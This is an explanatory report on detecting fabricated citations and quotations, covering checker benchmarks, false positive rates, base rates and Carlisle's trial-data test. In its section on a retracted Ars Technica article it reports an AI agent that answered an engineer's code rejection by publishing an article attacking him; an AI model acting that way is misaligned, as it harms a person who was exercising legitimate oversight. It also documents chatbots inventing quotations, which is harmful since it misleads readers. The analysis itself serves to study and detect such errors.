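Allowing GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference raised its detection rate by 13 percentage points, but also raised its false positive rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose from 12.7% (in the May run) to 43.1% when it could call the bibtex-updater tool. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match.

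To isolate the effect of this habit, they searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied three fixed rules to the same results:

| Flag the reference if | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| at least one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| at least two have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The false positive rates add up to 0.98, which is the average number of databases that failed to match a genuine reference. Each database therefore missed about a third of the genuine references on average, so a paper's absence from one of them is weak evidence of fabrication. It is unusual for a genuine paper to be missing from all three, but the rule that requires this misses most fakes in this benchmark, because many of them have a real title with false details, and a title search finds the real paper.

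A lookup can also fail for technical reasons. Kim and colleagues had to leave Semantic Scholar out of this comparison because it rejected their access key. A checker that treats such a failure as "no record found" will flag genuine references whenever a database is unavailable.

The rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, looks for database records that contradict a reference as well as for missing records. A record with the same title but different authors is much stronger evidence of fabrication than an empty search result. In the two-stage system, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make further lookups.

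Kim and colleagues treat the 99.0% detection rate as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater and the benchmark together. Some evidence suggests that the tool does not simply reproduce the benchmark's labels. When an audit found 52 real papers that the benchmark had labelled as fakes, bibtex-updater had already accepted 40 of them.

Claude contributed little to this score, because flagging all 237 references without a model would have given almost the same result. Claude flagged 151, cleared two and left 84 unresolved, which the researchers counted as flags.

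### Papers newer than the model

A model that works from memory can't recognise a paper published after its training data ends. Kim and colleagues gave the 12 models 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose to 75.9%, and eight models flagged between 60% and 89% of the references. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had more recent training data than most of the others, flagged only 7.3% and 12.0%. They may be better at allowing for unfamiliar papers, or these papers may have been in their training data.

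All 11 models tested on biomedical references from 2026 wrongly flagged at least 94% of the genuine ones. In 89% of these false alarms, the model gave the date as a reason, for example that 2026 was in the future. For biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, only 2% of false alarms mentioned the date. Reminding a model when its training data ends reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict. Database access may not solve the problem for the newest papers either, since databases take time to add them.

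### Clean benchmarks and real reference lists

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on two sets of references. The generated set has 3,586 clean records from bibliographic databases and 2,500 fakes made by altering such records. The real-world set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and scholarly sites. The table shows the share of genuine references that each checker wrongly flagged.

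| Checker | False positive rate, generated set | False positive rate, real-world set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 3.8% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references as fake in the generated set but flagged 1,379 in the real-world set. Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set is realistic because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the fakes in both. But that comparison covers only the fakes. GPTZero's false positive rate nearly tripled in the real-world set, so the generated set is a poor guide to how often checkers flag genuine references in real papers. The researchers also found that chatbots did not reliably search the web even when told to, which may help explain the erratic results.

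CiteTracer's test also combines manufactured fakes with fakes found in actual papers. It has 2,450 references made from real records and 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. CiteTracer accepted none of the 957 as real. It labelled 929 (97.1%) as hallucinated and the other 28 as "potential", meaning that a person should check them.

The 957 references are all fake, so they cannot be used to measure a false positive rate. They may also be easier than average to detect. Most came from ICLR 2026, which used an automated checker to screen submissions, so fakes that such checkers miss are probably under-represented. On the manufactured test, CiteTracer labelled 3.3% of genuine references as hallucinated when it received clean database entries. Errors in extracting references from a PDF raised that rate to 6.8%.

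Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five public tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong venues, wrong DOIs, and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
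| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the genuine references. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of genuine references (75%) than of problematic ones (73%), so its flags didn't help distinguish them. The sample is small, 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, and the tools accept different kinds of input, so these results can't establish a ranking. They are still much worse than the best benchmark scores. Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are useful for a first screening but that a person should check every flag.

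### Works that the databases lack

A checker can confirm a reference only if its sources list the work. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, which cover computational linguistics, computer science and some other sciences. It would probably find no record of a history book or a government report. Works in other languages can also be hard to match if the author has translated the title, or if the database spells the names differently in the Latin alphabet.

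The problem appears when references come from another scientific field. On a test set that combined biomedical references with computer science references from outside machine learning, bibtex-updater's false positive rate was 37.5%, partly because it treated ordinary variations as contradictions. Biomedical references often give authors' initials instead of full names, and a paper's online and print versions may have different years. When Kim and colleagues used standardised records of biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, the rate was 11.2%, but the tool could reach a verdict on only 29% of the genuine references. Adding the second stage, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the unresolved cases, raised that share to 100%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

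CiteTracer has a "potential" category for uncertain cases, which include names that may be nicknames or different transliterations, sources such as blog posts and software pages, and details that no database records. A checker with only "real" and "fake" labels must assign one of them even when the evidence is unclear. The genuine references in the main tests of HALLMARK and CiteTracer come largely from computer science, where databases are unusually complete, so the false positive rates in these tests are probably lower than they would be in the humanities.

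### Whether a wrong venue counts

Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types describe real works inaccurately: a wrong conference, a preprint cited as a published paper, a shortened author list, and a preprint with a wrong venue and year. A reader could still find the work in each case, and conferences disagree about whether such errors count as hallucinations. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2026 instructions for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, count a reference as hallucinated only if no document has a similar title. The instructions exclude wrong venues, swapped author lists and a few missing authors. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" as hallucinated. ACL made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them.

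The choice of definition changes a checker's measured performance. On HALLMARK's second test set, the two-stage system flagged 5.8% of the 312 genuine references and 99.3% of the 139 real works with wrong details. If those works count as genuine, its false positive rate rises to about 35%. The rate for bibtex-updater alone rises less, from 8% to about 24%, because it flagged only 60% of the works with wrong details. Under this definition, bibtex-updater scores higher than the two-stage system on Kim and colleagues' overall measure. If Kim and colleagues leave the disputed types out of the test, the two-stage system stays ahead.

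These rules would classify the MuSR reference differently. Under ICML's instructions, it would not count as hallucinated, because the title leads to a real paper. CiteAudit would classify it as fake, because one inconsistent field is enough. ICLR's wording does not make clear whether one false author, two missing authors and the wrong conference are egregious. CiteTracer avoids part of this problem by listing the fields that don't match the record, so an editor can apply the conference's own definition.

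## Invented and altered quotations

A model can cite a real source but quote words that do not appear in it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, had journalists check chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The table gives four examples from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), each with a different fault.

| Fault | What the chatbot wrote | What the record shows |
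|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | A Birmingham City Council spokesperson described measures to support employees (Perplexity) | The words are not in the cited source, and the BBC could not find them elsewhere |
| Altered quotation | "EU membership criteria remain unmet" (Perplexity, on Türkiye) | The European Parliament's wording was that the criteria "are not up for negotiation" |
| Wrong speaker | Volodymyr Zelensky called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" (ChatGPT) | Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, said this |
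| Unsupported claim | US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items" (Gemini) | The cited White House page describes the tariffs as a punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking |

Some quotations fall between these types. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau had called US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT moved the closing quotation mark to include the journalists' words "trade war", so only "stupid" is Trudeau's.

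Researchers who study citations often call an unsupported claim a "quotation error", even if the text has no quotation marks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, cite two studies of academic papers that found such errors in about 19% of 3,347 citations and 25% of 250. Those figures measure how often authors misdescribe their sources, not how often verbatim quotations are false.

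### How often models misquote

In May and June 2025, the EBU's journalists collected 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. They checked the wording and the speaker, and found significant problems in 12% of them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. An answer can contain several quotations, so the share of individual quotations with problems may be lower.

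An earlier BBC study counted individual quotations. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations that four chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. The two studies used different units, so comparing their results can't show whether chatbots improved in between.

Models can quote much more accurately when the source text is in their input. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 clinical questions, and told them to support every claim with a verbatim quotation. The table shows results for five of the models. The first two columns of figures are shares of each model's quotations, and the last is a share of its claims.

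| Model | Exact match | Match after allowing for formatting and ellipses | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |

A quotation that failed the test could be invented, a paraphrase, or real words from a different section of the guideline. An exact quotation did not always fully support the claim. Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but it quoted a recommendation that did not include when to start. The missing evidence was usually in the same guideline sections. When another model searched them, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

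*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports a similar result for interviews. It traced quotations that a model had extracted from transcripts and found all of them in the data. The model had shortened one with an ellipsis, as a human researcher might.

### Why a quotation is too short for authorship tests

No published study appears to have tested forensic statistics on invented quotations. The closest research is on authorship, where investigators compare how often writers use common words or short letter sequences.

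These tests need long samples. Suppose "of" makes up 3% of one speaker's words and 4% of another's. In 5,000 words, the first speaker should use it about 150 times and the second about 200. Each count typically varies by only 12 to 14 by chance, so the difference is easy to see. In a 20-word quotation, the expected counts are 0.6 and 0.8, so either speaker could easily use "of" once or not at all.

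*Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) cites a study by Eder, which found that reliable authorship attribution required about 5,000 words for English novels and 2,500 for Latin prose. With samples of 1,000 words, more than 60% of attributions were wrong.

Newer methods need less text. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could tell if two German social media texts had the same author. The F1 score of the standard methods rose from about 0.78 for texts of 25 words to almost 1.0 for texts of 900 words. Half of the pairs had the same author, so a program that called every pair a match would score 0.67. At the length of a typical quotation, the methods did only modestly better.

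Large language models can sometimes recognise a writer from one short text, mainly when the writer's work is familiar to them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writers of recent stories. It identified 13.8% of those who wrote fewer than 500 words and 43.3% of those who wrote more than 4,000. It did far better on comments by the Reddit users it rated as most familiar, giving the right username in all five runs for 92.7% of them.

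The same knowledge helps a model imitate people. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. For 74 (45%) of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated. An authorship test may therefore accept an invented quotation from a public figure whose style the model knows. The quotation's content is no more reliable as evidence, because a model will naturally invent words that suit the speaker, such as a remark about pay from a union leader.

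Invented quotations may have a recognisable style. Desai and colleagues had models write news articles from only a topic and a length, and had other models describe the results. According to these descriptions, Claude's articles gave speakers polished, aphoristic lines, and Gemini's were associated with invented sources and quotations. But press officers also write polished lines, and nobody has measured how often a test based on this style would flag genuine quotations.

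### Matching a quotation to its source

Comparing the quotation with its source is much more reliable. A program can do most of the work:

1. Normalise both texts, for example by removing capitals, footnote markers and differences between curly and straight quotation marks.
2. Search the source for short word sequences from the quotation, such as every run of four words.
3. Align the quotation with the closest passage.
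4. Measure the edit distance, which is the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other.
5. Check who said the words and in what context.

Normalisation matters because many differences are harmless. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing for differences in formatting and capitalisation raised the share of matching quotations by 24 percentage points.

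Edit distance has a more serious weakness. Suppose a researcher says, "We found no evidence that the drug lowers the risk of stroke in older patients", and a chatbot replaces "no" with "new". Nine of the quotation's 12 four-word sequences still occur in the source, so the search finds the right passage. With

similarity = 1 − edits / number of words in the longer version,

one edit in 15 words gives a similarity of 93%, although the quotation now has the opposite meaning.

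If the researcher's exact words were "We, um, we found no evidence that the drug lowers the risk of stroke in, you know, older patients", a reporter who removed the four extra words would leave the meaning intact but get a lower similarity. In a real case from the EBU study, Perplexity reworded a statement by Sharon Graham, who leads the British trade union Unite. Graham had objected to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation".

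| Change | Edits | Words in the longer version | Similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" becomes "new" | 1 | 15 | 93% | Reversed |
| A reporter tidies the researcher's speech | 4 | 19 | 79% | Unchanged |
| Perplexity rewords Graham's full sentence | 14 | 21 | 33% | Roughly the same |

A checker that accepted anything above 80% would pass only the version that reversed the meaning. It might also classify Graham's statement as invented, because only one of the 11 four-word sequences in Perplexity's version ("of up to £8,000") occurs in the original. A better program would show each changed word and have a person review any change to a negation, number or name.

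Ellipses create a similar loophole. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues used, a quotation with an ellipsis passes if its fragments of ten or more characters occur in the source in the right order. If a guideline contains the sentence "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke", then "The drug did … reduce the risk of stroke" would pass.

Even when a quotation's wording matches the source exactly, as ChatGPT's "balanced and fair" did, the speaker still needs to be checked. *QUILL* (2024) handles famous quotations by looking them up in a database and then confirming who said them. Asking a model to name the speaker from memory works much less well. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models genuine quotations and asked who wrote them. The best models named the right author for only about a quarter of the quotations, though they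 had no web access and most had reasoning turned off.

The context can also change what a correct quotation means. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as factual reporting. Gemini also added words to the quotation, but an accurate quotation would have misled readers too.

### A retracted article and a court brief

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had responded with an article attacking him. Ars Technica retracted its story two days later. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) acknowledged that the story contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", attributed to someone who had not said them. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the reporter lost their job.

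The false quotations supposedly came from Shambaugh's blog, which blocks AI agents. In a post quoted by OSnews, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and generated plausible quotations instead. Techdirt gives a similar summary of the reporter's account, in which Claude returned an error and the reporter, who was ill, turned to ChatGPT and did not check the result. Anyone could have found the problem without statistics by comparing the article with the blog post.

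Fabricated quotations have also appeared in court filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve a draft and had not read the new text before filing it. A few of the cited cases did not exist, but others were real and did not contain the quoted words, so checking only that each case existed would have missed those false quotations. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

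### Unrecorded speech and inaccessible sources

Quotations from court opinions and blog posts are easy to check because the exact text is available. Many conversations were never recorded, so failing to find a quotation from one proves little. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) faced this problem with 366 AI-written entries about one person's life. An AI auditor could not verify 29.5% of them, which included both invented events and real ones that left no record. The study therefore reports a rate of failed verification and calls an entry "fabricated" only when the evidence contradicts it.

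An editor can check an interview quotation against the reporter's notes or recording, or ask the speaker whether they said it. A denial is useful evidence but may not be conclusive, because people forget remarks and sometimes regret them.

If a thorough search finds no trace of a quotation, that is stronger evidence of invention in a chatbot's answer than in a reporter's article, because a reporter may have heard words that appear nowhere in writing. A chatbot that answers a question about the news has not interviewed anyone, so a genuine quotation in its answer must come from its training data, a retrieved page or something the user provided.

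The search may be incomplete, however, if the source is behind a paywall, deleted or closed to automated tools. A checker that sees only the first paragraphs of an article can't tell whether a quotation appears further down, and should report that it could not check. On Shambaugh's blog, for example, the block that keeps a chatbot from copying the real words also keeps an automated checker from reading them. Even when the page is open, a faithful English translation of a German remark has no exact match in the original, so someone who reads German has to judge whether the translation is fair.

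## How common fabricated references are and what a flag proves

How much a flag on a reference proves depends partly on how common fakes are, and several groups have now tried to measure that.

### The audit of 111 million references

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues published an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN mainly for social science) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched two bibliographic databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were websites and reports, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and to extract the remaining titles again, which cut it to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search then accounted for some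 of the rest.

Some genuine references still failed every search. To estimate how many, Zhao and colleagues looked at papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when language models could have contributed very little. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until then and later rose, most steeply from mid-2024. They count only the increase above that earlier level as hallucinated. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues also adjust for the venue of the cited work, so that a shift towards journals that databases cover poorly is not mistaken for a rise in fabricated references.

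| Source | Increase in unmatched references by August 2025 | Estimated fakes that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August, so the researchers fitted a growth curve to project the rest of the year and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. They call this estimate conservative because their search doesn't catch false references with real titles. The total is still uncertain because a third of the year is projected. Sampling adds to the uncertainty, since almost two thirds of the hallucinated references for August come from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined 10% of the papers and evidently scaled up the result.

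### Why other counts differ

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted a reference as failed only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and ignored wrong years and venues. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed, but about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two likely fakes.

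Those two figures are compatible, because if 0.7% of references fail independently of each other, 4.8% of papers with 50 references will have two or more failures. But a checker that wrongly flagged 0.7% of genuine references in the same way would give this result at a conference with no fakes. Russinovich and colleagues reduced that risk by rechecking unresolved references with a web search. They also found increases at several venues after ChatGPT's release, which a constant false positive rate can't explain.

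In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a program to examine 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. It flagged 2,530 references whose titles were less than 90% similar to any record it found. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking every flag and found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were non-academic sources such as websites, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. At least one invalid reference appeared in 1.07% of the 56,381 papers.

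Some of these errors have nothing to do with language models. Sixteen papers cite a machine-learning method called AugMix under the same wrong title, which may have come from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Comparing years helps separate such errors from newer ones. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference. At that rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had one, but about 235 did.

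Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that their program had accepted and found no fakes. This is reassuring, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 missed fakes.

GPTZero published a list of 100 fake references from NeurIPS 2025. By its own count, they appear in 51 of 4,841 accepted papers, or 1.1%, far fewer than Russinovich and colleagues found. The company published only confirmed cases and says it found hundreds more. Counts also depend on how a fake is defined. A real title with the wrong authors can count as a fake for Russinovich and colleagues but passes the title search that Xu and colleagues used.

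Two audits of PubMed Central differ even more. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, puts the Topaz group's rate for late 2025 at 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' sample averages 51 references per paper, so their rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times as many. Much of the gap may arise because the groups examined different references. Topaz and colleagues verified references that had a PubMed identifier, which a wholly invented work may well lack.

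### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value from the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Flagged fakes make up b × d of all references, and flagged genuine references make up (1 − b) × f, so

positive predictive value = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

On the HALLMARK benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, flagged 90.6% of fabricated references and 15.4% of genuine ones. The best two-stage system flagged 99.0% of fabricated references and 3.7% of genuine ones. If each checked 10,000 references, 100 of them fabricated, Claude would flag about 91 fabricated references and 1,525 genuine ones, so about 6% of its flags would be correct. The two-stage system would flag about 99 fabricated references and 366 genuine ones, so about 21% of its flags would be correct.

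| Share of references that are fabricated | Correct flags, Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | Correct flags, two-stage system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 10% | 40% | 75% |

When fakes are rare, most flags are right only if the false positive rate is below roughly the base rate. Xu and colleagues' program wrongly flagged only about 0.08% of genuine references, a far lower rate than either system in the table. But only about 0.03% of references, or one in 3,000, were confirmed invalid, so most of the program's flags were wrong.

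Other audits also had many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports 939 apparent fakes among 5,514 references in survey papers about AI. A further automatic analysis attributed 78.5% of the 939 to badly extracted text and found that only 5.1% resembled no known work. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's record was wrong, often because it had dropped "et al." Another 188 were acceptable variants. Tay ran a checker on 100 references from two academic search tools that retrieve real papers. The seven it marked as particularly suspicious were all real.

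| Audit | Flags examined | Judged invalid or fabricated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 | 739 | 29% |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 939 | 48 | 5% |
| Tay | 7 | 0 | 0% |

False alarms also accumulate over a whole paper. If a checker wrongly flags 3.7% of genuine references and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one reference in an honest paper with 40 references is

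1 − 0.963⁴⁰ = 0.78.

If false alarms were independent, keeping the chance of any in a paper with 40 references below 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.13% per reference. In practice they are probably not independent, because an author who translates one foreign title will often translate others. False alarms should therefore be concentrated in fewer papers.

### Why a total can be right when single verdicts are wrong

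A checker with mostly wrong flags can still give a good estimate of how many fakes there are. If F is the share of all references that it flags, rearranging the formula for the number of flags gives

b = (F − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the two-stage system flags 4.65% of a million references. Subtracting its false positive rate of 3.7% and dividing by 0.953 gives a base rate of 1%, with a sampling margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require knowing which flags are correct, because the total number of false positives is predictable.

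This works only if the false positive rate is accurate. If it were really 4.2%, the same flags would imply a base rate of about 0.5%, and a larger sample would not reveal the mistake. Zhao and colleagues measure the error rate in older papers from the same sources instead of relying on a benchmark. Their method assumes that this rate would otherwise have stayed the same, but it could have changed if, for example, authors began to cite more recent work that databases had not yet added.

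They also calculate the chance that an unmatched reference is hallucinated by dividing the increase by the total unmatched share. If 0.3% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and the increase is 0.39 percentage points, the chance is 0.39/0.69, or 57%. The other 43% of unmatched references are ordinary errors. Students checked 100 unmatched references from each of the four sources by hand, and the results agreed with the calculated shares to within sampling error. This supports the totals well, although a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

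### Carlisle's test of randomised trials

Fabricated data raise the same problem. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should differ beforehand in age, weight and other characteristics by about as much as chance would produce. The British anaesthetist John Carlisle built a test on this expectation. It has four steps, which Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, followed for 568 trials:

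1. Take each group's size, mean and standard deviation for every numerical characteristic measured before treatment.
2. Calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups in two or three ways, and keep the least extreme.
3. Convert each p-value to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. Add up the z-scores and divide by the square root of their number.
4. Convert the result back to a combined p-value. At one end of the scale the groups are unusually alike, and at the other they are unusually different.

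If trials are properly randomised and their characteristics are independent, every combined p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Suppose a trial reports five characteristics, each with a p-value of 0.90. None of these is remarkable alone, but each has a z-score of 1.28, which gives a combined z-score of 5 × 1.28/√5 = 2.87. Groups this similar should occur about once in 480 trials.

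In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 published trials. Extreme values appeared in 43% of the 72 trials that journals had retracted and in 15.2% of the other 5,015. The latter is about 260 trials more than expected, but the test can't identify which trials make up that excess. A threshold of one in 10,000 flagged 82 of the unretracted trials but only eight of the retracted ones, seven of them by the same lead author.

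False data are much easier to detect when individual patient data are available. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of the 153 with patient spreadsheets but only 2% of the 373 without. A spreadsheet can contain thousands of values, so Carlisle could look for copied blocks of rows and repeated sequences. When asked about one such sequence, the trial's authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

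The 44% does not estimate how common fabrication is, because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for suspicious trials, and later for all trials from the countries that submitted the most. "False data" also included wrong calculations, and one person made the judgements. The baseline test detected few of the trials with false data, since 61 of the 73 had a combined p-value above 0.01.

### Correlated measurements and rounding

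The strongest objection to the baseline test is that patients' characteristics are correlated. A group that happens to be heavier will probably also have higher blood pressure, so the second difference adds little evidence. In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 between the five z-scores would reduce the combined score from 2.87 to 1.40. A result that seemed to occur once in 480 trials would then occur about once in 12. Betensky and Chiou (2017) simulated properly randomised trials in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* and found that even moderate correlations can produce far too many false alarms.

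Klang and Olsson found extreme values in 26.2% of their trials, where chance would produce 10%. The figure fell to 9.2% when they assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all characteristics, but it is implausible that every pair in every trial is so strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.4, the figure was still 17.1%. Another 32 of the 149 extreme results could have come from papers that confused the standard deviation with the standard error, which is much smaller and measures the uncertainty of a mean.

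Rounding can mislead the test too. Suppose two groups of 100 people have mean ages of 49.51 and 50.49, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The p-value for the difference is 0.49. If the paper rounds both means to 50, the groups look identical and the p-value becomes 1. Carlisle uses simulations to allow for this. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compares p-values with those from many authentic trials instead of assuming that all values are equally likely.

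### What a small p-value means

A p-value of one in 10,000 is the chance of a result this extreme if the trial was honest and the test's assumptions hold. It is not the chance that the authors are innocent, which also depends on how common fabrication is and how often fabricated trials produce such results.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 trials are fabricated and the test flags 11% of them, the share of retracted trials that Carlisle's strict threshold caught. If the test's assumptions held exactly, it would flag 11 fabricated trials and about one honest trial, so 92% of flags would be correct. But the same threshold flagged 1.6% of the unretracted trials. At that rate, it would flag about 162 honest trials, and only 6% of flags would be correct. The 6% figure is too low if some of the unretracted trials contain undiscovered fraud, but the p-value alone can't determine the true percentage.

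Even an extremely small p-value may have an innocent cause. Carlisle's test gave a p-value below 1 in 10²¹ for the PREDIMED trial, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted. Carlisle describes it as an exception among the earlier cases because deceit was not the cause. Another trial reported 32 rates out of 100 patients, all of them even numbers such as 26 and 66. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in four billion times. That rules out chance, but someone who had 50 patients and mistook percentages for counts would produce the same pattern. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that published numbers can reveal a problem, but only an investigation can establish its cause.

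Running many tests produces extra false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Klang and Olsson used to compare groups of trials, is less strict. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The smallest passes because it is below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The next fails because it is above 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The procedure stops there, so only one of the three results below 0.05 remains significant.

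The correction has to include every test the investigator ran, not just those in the final report. It also accounts only for chance, not for errors such as a mislabelled column. Among Carlisle's unretracted trials, 43 had p-values below one in 10¹⁵, which would survive any reasonable correction even if such an error caused them.

### How conferences and arXiv act on flags

Conferences that screen reference lists rely on people to remove the false alarms. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 submissions. If each had 40 references, a checker with a false positive rate of 3.7% would wrongly flag about 29,000 references. ICLR has not published its own system's false positive rate but calls it "significant". The false alarms included foreign-language titles that authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, examined the flags first. The programme chairs then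 checked all of them by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

During final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL identified more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent works. It rejected them after human experts reviewed the automatic flags. Authors must go through the normal process to resubmit their papers.

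Tay reports that the preprint server arXiv may ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check text from a language model. Hallucinated references are one of arXiv's examples of such evidence. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. A checker's score would not meet that standard of evidence, but a thorough search by a person might.

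Even a confirmed fabricated reference doesn't show that a paper's results are false. NeurIPS said this after GPTZero published its findings, in a statement quoted by *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). An author may, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Fortune (2026) reports the stricter view that, under long-standing academic norms, a single fabricated citation would in principle justify rejection. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from papers with a small share of unmatched references, which fits careless use of a model better than wholesale fabrication.

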